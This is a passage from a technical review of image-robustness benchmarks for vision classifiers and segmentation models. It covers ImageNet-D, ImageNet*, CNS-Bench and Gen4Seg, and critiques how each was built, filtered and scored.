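Chatbots such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 answer in free text, which may not contain any of the 113 class names. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked them to identify the main object in the image by choosing between the true class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each chatbot's language model in brackets.

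| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 13B) | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA (Vicuna 13B) | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 13B) | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna 13B) | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Hermes-Yi-34B) | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 |

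A model that guesses gets 50% right. These scores are therefore not comparable with the 22% of CLIP ViT-B/16, which chose from the full list of classes. LLaVA's total of 49.65% is no better than tossing a coin, and its scores on textures and materials are worse. A rough correction for guessing is

corrected score = (accuracy − 50) / 50

For LLaVA-1.5, this gives 78% on ImageNet and 44% on ImageNet-D. The drop is 34 points, compared with 17 in the table, so the raw figures understate how much worse the chatbots do.

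The wrong option causes a bias in the opposite direction. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every image in ImageNet-D, so the wrong option is always a class that CLIP ranked above the true one. CLIP correctly classifies about three in four ImageNet photographs, and for those its top wrong class ranks below the true one. If Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure on both sets, the chatbots faced harder options on ImageNet-D as well as harder images.

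The published prompt also lists the true class first, which would help a model that tends to pick the first option. LLaVA's scores below 50% show that it did not consistently pick the first option.

LLaVA-NeXT scored lower on ImageNet-D than the older LLaVA-1.5 only in the version with the 34B language model. With the same language model as LLaVA-1.5, it scored about a point higher. Zhang and colleagues say LLaVA-NeXT is better on other benchmarks, and take its lower score here as evidence that ImageNet-D tests something distinctive. But the 34B version also did worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, so its lower score isn't specific to ImageNet-D.

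### Shared image encoders and other wrong options

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) explain in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* that LLaVA models usually process images with a frozen copy of CLIP's image encoder. The standard releases of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT use ViT-L/14-336px, which is one of ImageNet-D's surrogates. This encoder's errors helped determine which images were selected for the test, so these chatbots are not fully independent of the selection.

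Tu and colleagues retested LLaVA on ImageNet-D with four options instead of two, so guessing gives 25%. The three wrong options were the incorrect classes to which a separate model assigned the highest confidence. They ran the test separately with ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-L/14-336 and SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, as that model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the background images. Both LLaVA models use a 7B version of Vicuna.

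| Tested model | Options from ResNet-50 | Options from SigLIP | Options from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 97 | 65 | 69 |
| LLaVA with CLIP's encoder | 92 | 57 | 57 |
| LLaVA with SigLIP's encoder | 92 | 59 | 59 |

Changing the wrong answer options lowered the accuracy of LLaVA with CLIP's encoder by 35 points on the same images. That is about twice the difference between LLaVA-1.5's scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-D in the two-option test. A chatbot's score on ImageNet-D therefore means little unless the options are described.

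LLaVA avoided many of the errors made by a surrogate that shared its encoder. When CLIP was used to select the answer options, CLIP itself chose correctly for 14% of the background images, and LLaVA with the same encoder did so for 57%. The encoder's output must therefore contain information about the object that CLIP does not use when it matches images to class names. Tu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's language model helps to separate easily confused classes. Replacing CLIP's encoder with SigLIP's raised accuracy by only 2 to 7 points across the three types of image with Vicuna, but by 13 to 18 points with Llama 2. How much sharing an encoder lowers accuracy thus depends on the rest of the system, and some of the gain from SigLIP may reflect that it is a better encoder.

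CLIP's 14% accuracy is odd because ViT-L/14-336 was a surrogate and should have failed on every image. The likely reason is a small difference in set-up, such as the wording of the text that CLIP compares with the image. If so, about one in seven of the selected failures were so marginal that this difference reversed them.

SigLIP's score with its own options is the most informative figure for newer models. The list always includes the wrong class that SigLIP ranks highest, so SigLIP picks the true class only when it would also have ranked that class first among all the candidates. Its scores of 65% on backgrounds and 61% on textures and materials are therefore equivalent to accuracy in open classification, where the original paper's CLIP models scored about 22%. Much of ImageNet-D's difficulty had disappeared for SigLIP, which was not used to select the images.

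Scores for chatbots released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and the language models in Tu and colleagues' tests date from 2023. A new test could avoid the two-option format. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes two alternatives for ImageNet: putting all 1,000 class names in the prompt, or accepting a free-form answer and matching it to the class name with the closest meaning. For multiple choice, it repeats the test with the options in different orders and excludes wrong options that also describe something in the image.

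## ImageNet* and CNS-Bench: generated weather and style, from on/off to graded

ImageNet* and CNS-Bench are sets of generated images that show ImageNet's objects in unusual weather, lighting or styles. Both papers first adapted the image generator to ImageNet so that even pictures without added snow or fog would resemble those in the dataset. ImageNet* (2023) either adds a change or leaves it out, while CNS-Bench (2025) adds it in steps, so a tester can see how much snow, for example, a classifier can tolerate.

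### Empty plates

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ImageNet*, shows why the generator needs adapting. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for photos of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier labeled 2% of them correctly.

Empty plates were a bigger problem for the classifier than grass. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, but nearly all of Stable Diffusion's plates were empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. With the adapted generator, putting plates in the grass lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, and emptying them lowered it to 6%. To confirm that emptiness was the cause, Vendrow and colleagues also tested the classifier on their own photographs of a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass.

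They call this kind of unintended difference a *confounding shift*. ImageNet-D's prompts also used plain class names, so some errors on that benchmark may have a similar cause.

### Learning a word for each class

ImageNet* adapts the generator through *textual inversion*, a method that Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word*. A text-to-image model first converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Textual inversion finds an embedding for a made-up word, S*, that stands for whatever a few example pictures show. It uses the model's original training task, predicting the noise added to a picture, with prompts such as "a photo of S*", but adjusts only the embedding of S* to reduce the error.

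Gal and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times. The new word then works in other prompts, such as "an oil painting of S*". They developed the method for particular objects or styles, using three to five pictures of each. Vendrow and colleagues instead learned one word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the training photographs of that class. Their word for "plate" produces plates with food on them.

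Dünkel and colleagues use the same technique in CNS-Bench, where it reduces the gap between real and synthetic images but does not close it. In a test on 100 classes without any added shift, the FID, which measures distance from ImageNet, fell from 33.8 with plain class names to 27.1 with the learned words, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 68% to 74%.

### Prompts for 23 shifts

To make the test images, Vendrow and colleagues put the learned words into prompts for 23 shifts: six backgrounds, three kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, five colours, three artistic styles, and an added person or flower. They then used CLIP to check how well each image matched one caption naming the class and another naming the shift.

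They set the class threshold at the score that 80% of real validation photographs of that class would reach. For the shift threshold, they looked at small samples of images with different scores and chose the lowest score at which every sampled image showed the shift. The table gives the pass rate for some of the prompts.

| Prompt | Images kept (%) |
|---|---|
| No shift | 92.6 |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9 |
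| In the grass | 80.3 |
| In the snow | 73.2 |
| In the fog | 59.3 |
| In the rain | 48.3 |
| Orange object | 41.0 |
| Embroidery | 33.0 |
| With a person | 29.9 |

Images generated without a shift passed the class check more often than real photographs would. CLIP apparently scores them as more typical of their class, so they may also be easier to classify.

The filter leaves some classes with few images or none, so Vendrow and colleagues counted only classes with at least five remaining images and compared each shift with unshifted images of the same classes. The comparison is fair within a shift, but the accuracy drops for different shifts, such as rain and embroidery, may come from different sets of classes.

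Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked five of the shifts by looking at grids of 48 images and picking out those that showed a named class or a named shift. For both class and shift, they picked images from ImageNet* more often than images from a Bing search. Images retrieved from LAION, a large collection of captioned web pictures, showed the shift about as often as those from ImageNet* but were more likely to lack the object. Filtering improved the ImageNet* results for both class and shift.

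### Shifts that better models handle better

Vendrow and colleagues describe each shift by two numbers. The *impact* is the average accuracy that models lose under the shift. To get the *slope*, they plot many models' accuracy under the shift against their accuracy on unshifted generated images and fit a straight line. If the slope is 0.5, a model that is 4 points more accurate on unshifted images is expected to be only 2 points more accurate under the shift.

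Placing objects in water and showing them in studio lighting had a similar impact, but water had the higher slope, so switching to a generally more accurate model should help more with water than with studio lighting. Lighting shifts tended to have lower slopes than background shifts, with colour shifts in between. The results for pencil sketches and embroidery were far from those for all the other shifts. Averaging over the 23 shifts would hide these differences.

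### From a prompt to a slider

Dünkel and colleagues first tried to control the amount of snow by gradually shifting the prompt's embedding from "a dog" to "a dog in snow". This worked for some classes, but for others the layout changed, the pictures became unrealistic, or the snow did not increase steadily.

CNS-Bench uses *concept sliders* instead, which come from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023). A concept slider is a small add-on to the image generator that strengthens one attribute, such as a person's age, by an adjustable amount. It uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a cheap way to retrain large language models. LoRA freezes the network's weights W and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables of numbers, B and A:

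new weights = W + s · B · A

A 1,000 × 1,000 layer has a million weights. If B is 1,000 × 4 and A is 4 × 1,000, training has to find only 8,000 numbers. The factor s is the slider's *scale*. At s = 0 the network is unchanged, and a user can increase s without retraining.

To train an age slider, Gandikota and colleagues compare the noise p that the original network predicts for different phrases. The network with the slider learns to match

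target = p(person) + η · (p(old person) − p(young person))

where η is a fixed weight. The difference in brackets represents the direction from young to old, and the slider learns to add it to any picture of a person.

In CNS-Bench, one phrase names a class and the other names the same class under a shift, such as "bison" and "bison in heavy snow". (The formula printed in the paper adds the two predictions, which would roughly double the noise, so it presumably leaves out a subtraction or a weight.) Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate slider for each combination of class and shift because snow, for instance, looks different on a jeep than on a dog. Training the 1,400 sliders took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took about 350. *FreeSliders* (2025) proposes sliders that need no training.

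Separate sliders also learn what tends to accompany a shift in the real world. A slider for a canoe in heavy snow might also freeze the lake, and a classifier that relied on open water would then fail because of the ice rather than the snow. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that a failure can't always be attributed to the intended shift alone.

### Why the slider is off at first

A diffusion model sets the rough layout of an image in the early denoising steps and adds the details later, so a slider that is active from the start can change an object's shape or position. CNS-Bench keeps the slider off for the first 25 of 100 denoising steps. All versions of an image start from the same noise and share those 25 steps, so they normally have the same layout, and the slider then changes their appearance.

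Gandikota and colleagues had also switched their sliders on late in the generation process. Compared with a method that edits prompts as LANCE does, their age slider changed the picture less overall (0.06 versus 0.15 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference) but made the requested change more strongly, as scored by CLIP.

The scale of a slider has no physical unit, unlike the thickness of fog in Kar and colleagues' formula. When Dünkel and colleagues increased the scale by 0.5, the image matched the shift better, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. A scale of 2 also need not be equally strong for snow and graffiti. For pixel-space corruptions, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the range of severities to how people perceive the change in an image.

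### The dataset and its failure points

CNS-Bench has 14 shifts:

- Eight styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo.
- Six kinds of weather or bad air: heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes. For each class and shift, Dünkel and colleagues generated 50 pictures, each at six scales (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5), for a total of 420,000 images. They kept a picture only if all six versions passed filtering, which left 192,168 images, or 32,028 per scale.

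This rule makes the scales comparable because the same pictures appear at each one. It also favours pictures in which the object stays recognisable at scale 2.5, so the benchmark probably understates the average damage the sliders do. ResNet-50 classified 91% of the unshifted images in the finished benchmark correctly, compared with 74% in the earlier check without filtering. The filter probably accounts for much of that difference, though the two checks may have used different classes or versions of the network.

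With several versions of the same picture, one can find a classifier's *failure point*, the smallest scale at which it gets the picture wrong. If a model recognises a bison at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point for that picture is 1.5, even if it is right again at 2. The published images locate this point only to the nearest half step, but anyone can generate finer steps with the released sliders.

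Counting the failure points at each scale shows whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. The number of failures rises gradually for snow, while most failures for cartoons occur at around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifier may start to predict "comic book" there, since this is also an ImageNet class. That prediction would describe the picture correctly but count as an error, much as "malamute" did for LANCE's dog sleds. The plush toy shift may have a similar problem, because ImageNet has a class for teddy bears.

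### Four checks for out-of-class images

As the scale increases, the slider can destroy the object. To measure this, Dünkel and colleagues made 24,000 images with the snow and cartoon sliders and discarded those whose unshifted version was already doubtful, leaving about 18,000. They accepted an image without inspection if it matched the class name well enough on CLIP and if a strong model and at least one of three others classified it correctly. Two people then judged whether each of the remaining 2,700 or so images showed the class, some of its features, or something else. An image counted as out of class if either person said it did not show the class.

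The middle column of the table gives the share of these images that clearly showed the class. The last column, from a separate study of the finished benchmark, gives the share of images in which people could clearly identify the shift.

| Scale | Class clear, before filtering (%) | Shift clear, after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 92 | 49 |
| 2.0 | 84 | 76 |
| 2.5 | 71 | 84 |

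At scale 1, nearly all the objects were intact, but three quarters of the images did not clearly show the shift. Doing well at this scale is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust. By scale 2.5, most of the shifts were visible, but 29% of the unfiltered images no longer clearly showed the class.

The filter has four parts, which measure:

1. how well the image matches a caption naming the class, according to CLIP;
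2. how well it matches a caption naming the class and the shift, also according to CLIP;
3. how similar it is to its own unshifted version in CLIP's image features;
4. how similar it is to that version in the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels or captions.

The program removes an image if at least two of the four scores are too low. It can compare an image with its unshifted version only because each picture exists at several scales. None of the four checks uses a network trained to classify ImageNet, since such a network might remove images that are difficult for the tested classifiers.

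On the labelled images, the four-part filter removed 88% of the out-of-class images and 12% of the valid ones. CLIP's match with the class name alone removed 90% and 36%. In a set of 1,000 images of which 100 are out of class, the two filters would do the following:

| | CLIP alone | Four-part filter |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images removed | 90 | 88 |
| Valid images removed | 324 | 108 |
| Out-of-class images left | 10 | 12 |
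| Valid images left | 576 | 792 |
| Share out of class afterwards | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The assumed 10% is realistic, since about 9% of the 18,000 images did not clearly show their class. Both filters leave a fairly clean set, but CLIP alone discards three times as many valid images as the four-part filter. Many of these images are hard, so discarding them makes the test easier. ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on the images that passed CLIP's check than on those that people had approved. Its loss on the images that passed the four-part filter was close to its loss on the human-approved ones. ImageNet* also relies on CLIP alone but uses different thresholds, so its error rates may not be the same.

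The filter's scores may somewhat overstate how well it works across the whole benchmark. Dünkel and colleagues apparently chose the thresholds on the same labelled images they used to measure the filter, and those images cover only two of the 14 shifts.

In a final user study, seven people checked 300 random images from the finished benchmark, with two people judging each image. They found three out-of-class images, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The share is likely to be higher at the strongest settings. If the filter worked equally well at every scale, about 5% of the images left at scale 2.5 would not clearly show their class, counting those that show only some of its features.

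### Generated weather and real photographs

Dünkel and colleagues compared their weather sliders with *OOD-CV*, a collection of real photographs by Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021). *OOD-CV* covers ten kinds of object, including cars and motorbikes, and labels each test photograph as unusual in the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings, or in the weather. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly classified 85.2% of ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell 16 points in unusual weather, more than for any other kind of change.

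For the comparison, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs. They then tested it on the real weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten kinds of object in snow, rain and fog. The network scored about 95% on the generated images up to scale 1.5. Its accuracy began to fall at scale 2, most of all in fog, but stayed above its accuracy on the real photographs even at scale 3:

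| Real weather | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |
| All | 500 | 68.4 |

They attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as noise, small image size, poor quality and partly hidden objects. If so, the slider isolates the effect of the weather, while OOD-CV mixes it with other problems. However, Zhao and colleagues write that they removed photographs with more than one unusual factor by hand. Both statements could be true, since noise and image size are not among the five factors Zhao and colleagues labelled.

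Some of the gap probably arises because the generated images are easier to recognize even without bad weather. The network scored about 95% on generated images with little or no visible snow, whereas Zhao and colleagues' network scored 85.2% on ordinary photographs. The two networks were trained separately but scored almost the same in real bad weather, at 68.4% and about 69%. If they would also score about the same on ordinary photographs, the generated images are about 10 points easier to begin with. The sliders may also produce milder or more typical weather than people photograph. The fog result is the least certain because it is based on only 24 photographs, which gives a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way.

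Two other results give some support to generated shifts. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and their own generated images. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a set of real paintings, cartoons, toys and similar depictions, but fell by 2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The generated styles so have something in common with real ones, although the study did not compare this with training on unshifted generated images. In medical imaging, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* that generated changes, such as a different type of scanner, predicted performance on real shifted X-rays and mammograms better than changes in brightness or contrast did.

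### Architecture, size and pretraining

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table compares five trained on the same data, with broadly similar numbers of parameters. VMamba is a *state-space model*, which reads the patches of an image in sequence and carries a running summary from one to the next, while a transformer compares the patches with each other directly. Accuracy is averaged over all 14 shifts. Lower is better in the last two columns.

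| Model | Accuracy at scale 0 (%) | At 1.5 | At 2.5 | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-B (state-space) | 91 | 89 | 80 | 37.1 | 57.4 |
| DeiT3-B (transformer) | 91 | 88 | 79 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 93 | 89 | 79 | 35.9 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 89 | 85 | 73 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87 | 82 | 69 | 56.9 | 92.6 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from the relative scores that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. The evidence is thin because it comes from one state-space model, which is only a point more accurate than DeiT3 and ConvNeXt at the strongest setting. ConvNeXt comes first on plain mCE, which also rewards accuracy on unshifted images. It also overtakes DeiT3 when they use a fitted line to correct for accuracy on unshifted images.

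The training recipe matters more than the type of network. DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 are transformers of the same size trained on the same photographs, but DeiT3's newer recipe lowers the relative mCE from 92.6 to 61.0.

Larger models generally did better. Within the DeiT3 family, relative mCE fell from 74.7 for the small version (22 million parameters) to 57.4 for the large one (304 million), though the huge version (632 million) scored 58.2. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger models' higher accuracy on ordinary images, because size brought no further benefit once they controlled for that accuracy.

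The pretraining comparison used versions of ViT-B/16. Training only on ImageNet's labels gave a relative mCE of 92.6, and pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection, reduced it to 72.2. Three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels before the final training, scored 73.2 (MAE), 66.9 (MoCo v3) and 63.6 (DINO).

The paper concludes that self-supervised pretraining helps more than additional labelled data, but MAE, which is self-supervised, does slightly worse than the model with additional data. The supplement lists DINO at 67.6 instead of 63.6, which would put it just behind MoCo v3. DeiT3, trained only with labels, beats all three, so part of the apparent benefit of self-supervision comes from comparing it with a weak supervised recipe.

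CLIP and DINOv2 models have some of the best relative scores in the full list, at 22.8 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 34.9 for a large DINOv2. However, the filter uses networks from both families to remove images that those networks do not match to the class, so the lead these models have over others may be smaller than it appears.

Dünkel and colleagues also tested a *diffusion classifier*, which picks the class name that best helps a diffusion model predict the noise in a picture. On about 12,000 snow and cartoon images, it lost an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for MAE, so being able to generate images did not make it better at recognising altered ones.

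### Rankings that change with severity

For paintings, the models' ranking depends on how strong the style is. ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales but more at high ones. ConvNeXt's failures increase sharply at scale 1.5, while DeiT3's build up gradually. For cartoons, the ranking is the same at every scale.

These rankings compare how much accuracy each model loses, not how accurate it is. ViT's starting accuracy, averaged over all shifts, is 4 to 6 points below that of VMamba, DeiT3 and ConvNeXt, so it can lose less accuracy under a faint painting style and still make more mistakes than they do.

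Small differences at low scales can also be due to chance. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if their one-sigma confidence intervals overlap. Each shift has an average of about 2,290 images per scale, so the interval for a model with 80% accuracy is roughly ±0.8 percentage points. This test is lenient because a one-sigma interval misses the true value about a third of the time, but the paper's plots show some changes in model order with differences larger than the interval.

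An average over the scales can hide such differences. Suppose one model loses 0, 1, 2, 6 and 21 points at five increasing severities, and another loses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both lose 6 points on average. The first would be the better choice for a camera used only in light snow, and the second for one that has to work in blizzards.

ImageNet-C already included graded severity. When Dünkel and colleagues applied its contrast corruption at seven strengths, the ranking of the models again changed with the strength. Testers can therefore find such reversals with a simple pixel-space filter if they report the results for each severity separately.

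## Gen4Seg and later editing benchmarks for segmentation, detection and robotics

A classification label applies to the whole picture, so it stays correct if an edit makes a dog slightly wider. *Segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel and *detection* draws a box around each object, so their labels also record where the dog is. If an edit moves the dog's outline, the segmentation label is wrong at every pixel between the old outline and the new one, and a model that segments the edited picture perfectly loses points.

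Segmentation and detection accuracy is usually measured by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that prediction and label share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an edit widens a square object by 2 pixels on every side, and a perfect model finds the new outline while the label keeps the old one. The IoU is 100² / 104², or 92%, if the object was 100 pixels wide, but only 20² / 24², or 69%, if it was 20 pixels wide. Segmentation benchmarks report the IoU averaged over all classes (mIoU).

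Exact edits remain difficult for image-editing models. *PaintBench* (2026) tests 11 models on 1,920 precise edits, such as geometric transformations and colour changes that follow a formula, and scores the results pixel by pixel. The best model reaches an mIoU of 17.1%. A robustness benchmark needs less precision, since an edit that adds wood grain to an airplane can place the grain anywhere as long as it stays within the airplane's outline.

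### Keeping an edit inside the outline

Gen4Seg, the tool from Yin and colleagues, reuses the original photograph's segmentation label. It changes an object's appearance in four steps:

1. LLaVA writes a short caption, such as "an airplane on the ground".
2. LLaMA 3, a language model, changes one attribute, for example to "a wooden airplane model on the ground".
3. The program inverts the photograph into static and runs Stable Diffusion 2.1 forward twice, once with each caption. It copies internal features from the first run into the second to preserve the layout.
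4. The object's mask and the segmentation label constrain the second run.

The fourth step is meant to prevent *edits leakage*, in which a change intended for one object also alters its surroundings. For example, a request for a pink couch might also tint the carpet. This happens because the diffusion model's attention maps, which link each word to a region, locate objects only roughly. Segmentation models can react to small changes anywhere in a picture, so a tinted carpet could lower a model's score even though the carpet's label is still correct.

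Gen4Seg uses three constraints. One adjusts the half-finished image to reduce

L = (1 − s)²

where s is the edited words' share of the attention, averaged over the pixels inside the mask. The program repeats this until L is no more than 0.2, when the words have about 55% of the attention there. The printed formula ignores pixels outside the mask, which may be why some attention remained on the background in the paper's tests.

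The next constraint restores the background from the first run after every denoising step. ImageNet-E uses the same operation to protect the object instead. The last constraint is *ControlNet*, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a drawn layout, which here is the segmentation label.

Yin and colleagues tested the constraints separately using the DINO distance, which measures how much the structure of an image has changed. It was 0.052 without any constraint, 0.048 with ControlNet alone, 0.036 with the attention adjustment alone and 0.010 with background restoration alone. All three together reduced the distance to 0.005, so background restoration, which is simple copying, accounts for most of the reduction. With all three, CLIP matched 74% of the edited images to the new caption rather than the old one, compared with 59% without constraints.

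Copying the background leaves artifacts along the object's boundary. In *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024) had given this as a reason to avoid copying. Each cell of Stable Diffusion's compressed image also represents 8 × 8 pixels, so a mask at that resolution can't follow a cat's whiskers.

Gen4Seg had a DINO distance of 0.004 on material edits, compared with 0.038 for Prompt-to-Prompt, the editing method behind LANCE. But an editor that changed nothing would get a perfect score of 0. DINO distance also does not measure how many pixels along the outline still match the label, which matters most for a segmentation benchmark.

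### Moving and shrinking objects

To move or shrink an object, Gen4Seg cuts it out and sends each of its pixels p to a new position:

p′ = E · p + B

E sets the scale and B sets the shift. The program transforms the label in the same way, so the label still follows the object's outline. An inpainting model then fills the uncovered area. LLaVA suggests what belongs there, and ControlNet receives the new label, which makes the model less likely to paint a second dog into the gap. These two forms of guidance lowered the FID from 36.1 to 24.6.

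Yin and colleagues score only the object in these tests, so label errors in the refilled background do not directly affect the score. They use strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 for both size and position. The results and the supplement are consistent with 0.4 shrinking the object more, although they write in one passage that a lower value means a smaller object.

### A filter that removes a model's errors

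The program first discards whole images with low CLIP scores. One test, also used in LANCE, checks whether the image changed in the same direction as the caption. Other tests compare the edited image with the original and with the new caption.

It then uses UperNet, a segmentation model trained on real photographs, as a surrogate model to look for doubtful regions in the remaining images. For each class, the program computes UperNet's average cross-entropy loss per pixel on real photographs. In an edited image, it excludes every pixel whose loss is more than twice or less than half the average for its class.

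Many excluded regions lie along object boundaries or contain nonsensical content, so the filter catches bad edits, but it can also remove valid, difficult pixels. When UperNet misclassifies a pixel, it gives the correct class a probability below 0.5, so the loss is above 0.69. If a class has an average loss below 0.35, the rule removes every pixel of that class that UperNet gets wrong. Unlike the surrogates in ImageNet-D, UperNet makes the test easier, especially for models that share its weaknesses. Yin and colleagues recognise that informative edits also raise the loss, and say they chose the factor of 2 to avoid removing too much.

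For a class with an average loss of 0.2, the lower limit also excludes pixels where UperNet gives the correct class a probability above 90%. Segmentation models are often that confident about the interior of an object, so the rule could exclude much of the image. Yet only 14 of 200 sampled images had doubtful regions covering more than a tenth of their area. The program may apply the rule differently from the paper's description.

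Replacing UperNet with the stronger Mask2Former raised the number of such images from 14 to 23. With those images removed, CLIP's agreement with the edits was 90.3%, compared with 87.9% for UperNet. Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate matters little. This may be true of image quality, but they did not test whether the choice changes the models' scores or ranking in the benchmark.

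People also selected the best images by hand, and left out animals and humans facing the camera because the diffusion model often distorts faces.

### Results on Pascal-EA and COCO-EA

Yin and colleagues used Gen4Seg to build two benchmarks. Pascal-EA comes from Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, and COCO-EA comes from COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, including backgrounds such as grass. For appearance edits, they used only photographs whose largest object covers more than 20% of the picture. Pascal-EA has 805 images for appearance edits and 848 for geometry edits, while COCO-EA has 2,879 for appearance and 3,034 for geometry.

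The table shows the average mIoU of 13 models, in percent. The geometry rows have their own baseline because they count only the object.

| Test images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Reconstructions, no edit | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| Colour | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| Material | 60.04 | 39.15 |
| Weather | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| Style | 76.15 | 35.59 |
| Original photographs, object only | 72.76 | 23.61 |
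| Size 0.2 | 71.25 | 21.82 |
| Size 0.4 | 69.65 | 20.13 |
| Position 0.2 | 70.92 | 22.43 |
| Position 0.4 | 69.45 | 21.62 |

Reconstruction alone lowers scores by about a point, so inversion explains little of the loss from appearance edits. The geometry tests, like those in ImageNet-E, have no matching control. The lack of a control matters more here because the drops are only 1 to 4 points.

On Pascal-EA, material edits lower scores by 23 points, more than any other change in appearance. On COCO-EA, all 13 models score lower on style than on material, probably because a material edit affects one object, while a style edit affects the whole picture and so more of COCO's many classes. The paper's statement that all models are more vulnerable to material than to any other change in appearance therefore doesn't hold for COCO-EA.

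Some of the loss on Pascal-EA may also come from doubtful labels. The instructions to LLaMA 3 give "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example of changing a cat's material. The object is still labelled "cat", though it would be reasonable for a model not to classify a sculpture as a cat. Material edits can also change the colour, since the diffusion model tends to make wooden things brown.

The 2024 version of Pascal-EA produced much larger drops for some attributes, with 8 to 12 points for colours, 19 to 31 for materials and 57 for sketches. The attributes were deliberately unusual, such as violet objects and paper surfaces. The size of a drop therefore depends heavily on the prompts and the editor, even when the source photographs are the same.

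### Open-vocabulary models

Five of the 13 models are *open-vocabulary*, meaning they take class names as text and can segment classes outside a fixed list. They usually have stronger image encoders and more training data than the other eight. To compare robustness, Yin and colleagues divide a model's average mIoU on edited images by its mIoU on unedited images. The table averages their published ratios for each group.

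| Models | Appearance, Pascal-EA | Appearance, COCO-EA | Geometry, Pascal-EA | Geometry, COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 4 transformer | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 5 open-vocabulary | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Open-vocabulary models keep the most accuracy when appearance changes, but have no advantage over the other transformers when an object moves or shrinks. Filtering with UperNet, which has a convolutional backbone, should favour convolutional networks if it favours any group. Convolutional networks still lose the most accuracy when appearance changes, so the filter is unlikely to be the cause of that gap.

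The 2024 version found that open-vocabulary models were not necessarily more robust to changes in appearance, so the newer result may depend on the milder edits. The geometry result also has limits. When Yin and colleagues shrank objects much further, to a strength of 0.8, the older DeepLabV3+ kept 15% of its original mIoU on Pascal-EA and the open-vocabulary model SEEM kept 27%. On COCO-EA, DeepLabV3+ kept 47% and SEEM kept 48%. The paper calls the models comparable on both datasets.

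Training methods also affected performance on geometry and appearance edits differently. CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with a patch from another, raised Mask2Former's geometry ratio on Pascal-EA from 0.94 to 0.98 but lowered its appearance ratio from 0.89 to 0.83. AugMix raised the model's mIoU on reconstructions from 87.5% to 91.6% but lowered it on changed materials from 61.5% to 56.8%.

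Gen4Seg can also produce training images. Training a street-scene model with generated weather raised its average mIoU on real photographs of rain, fog, snow and night from 41.5% to 46.7%, but lowered its mIoU on ordinary street photographs from 70.5% to 65.8%. An earlier method based on a different kind of generator scored higher on both sets of photographs.

### RoboStressBench: checking the label after the edit

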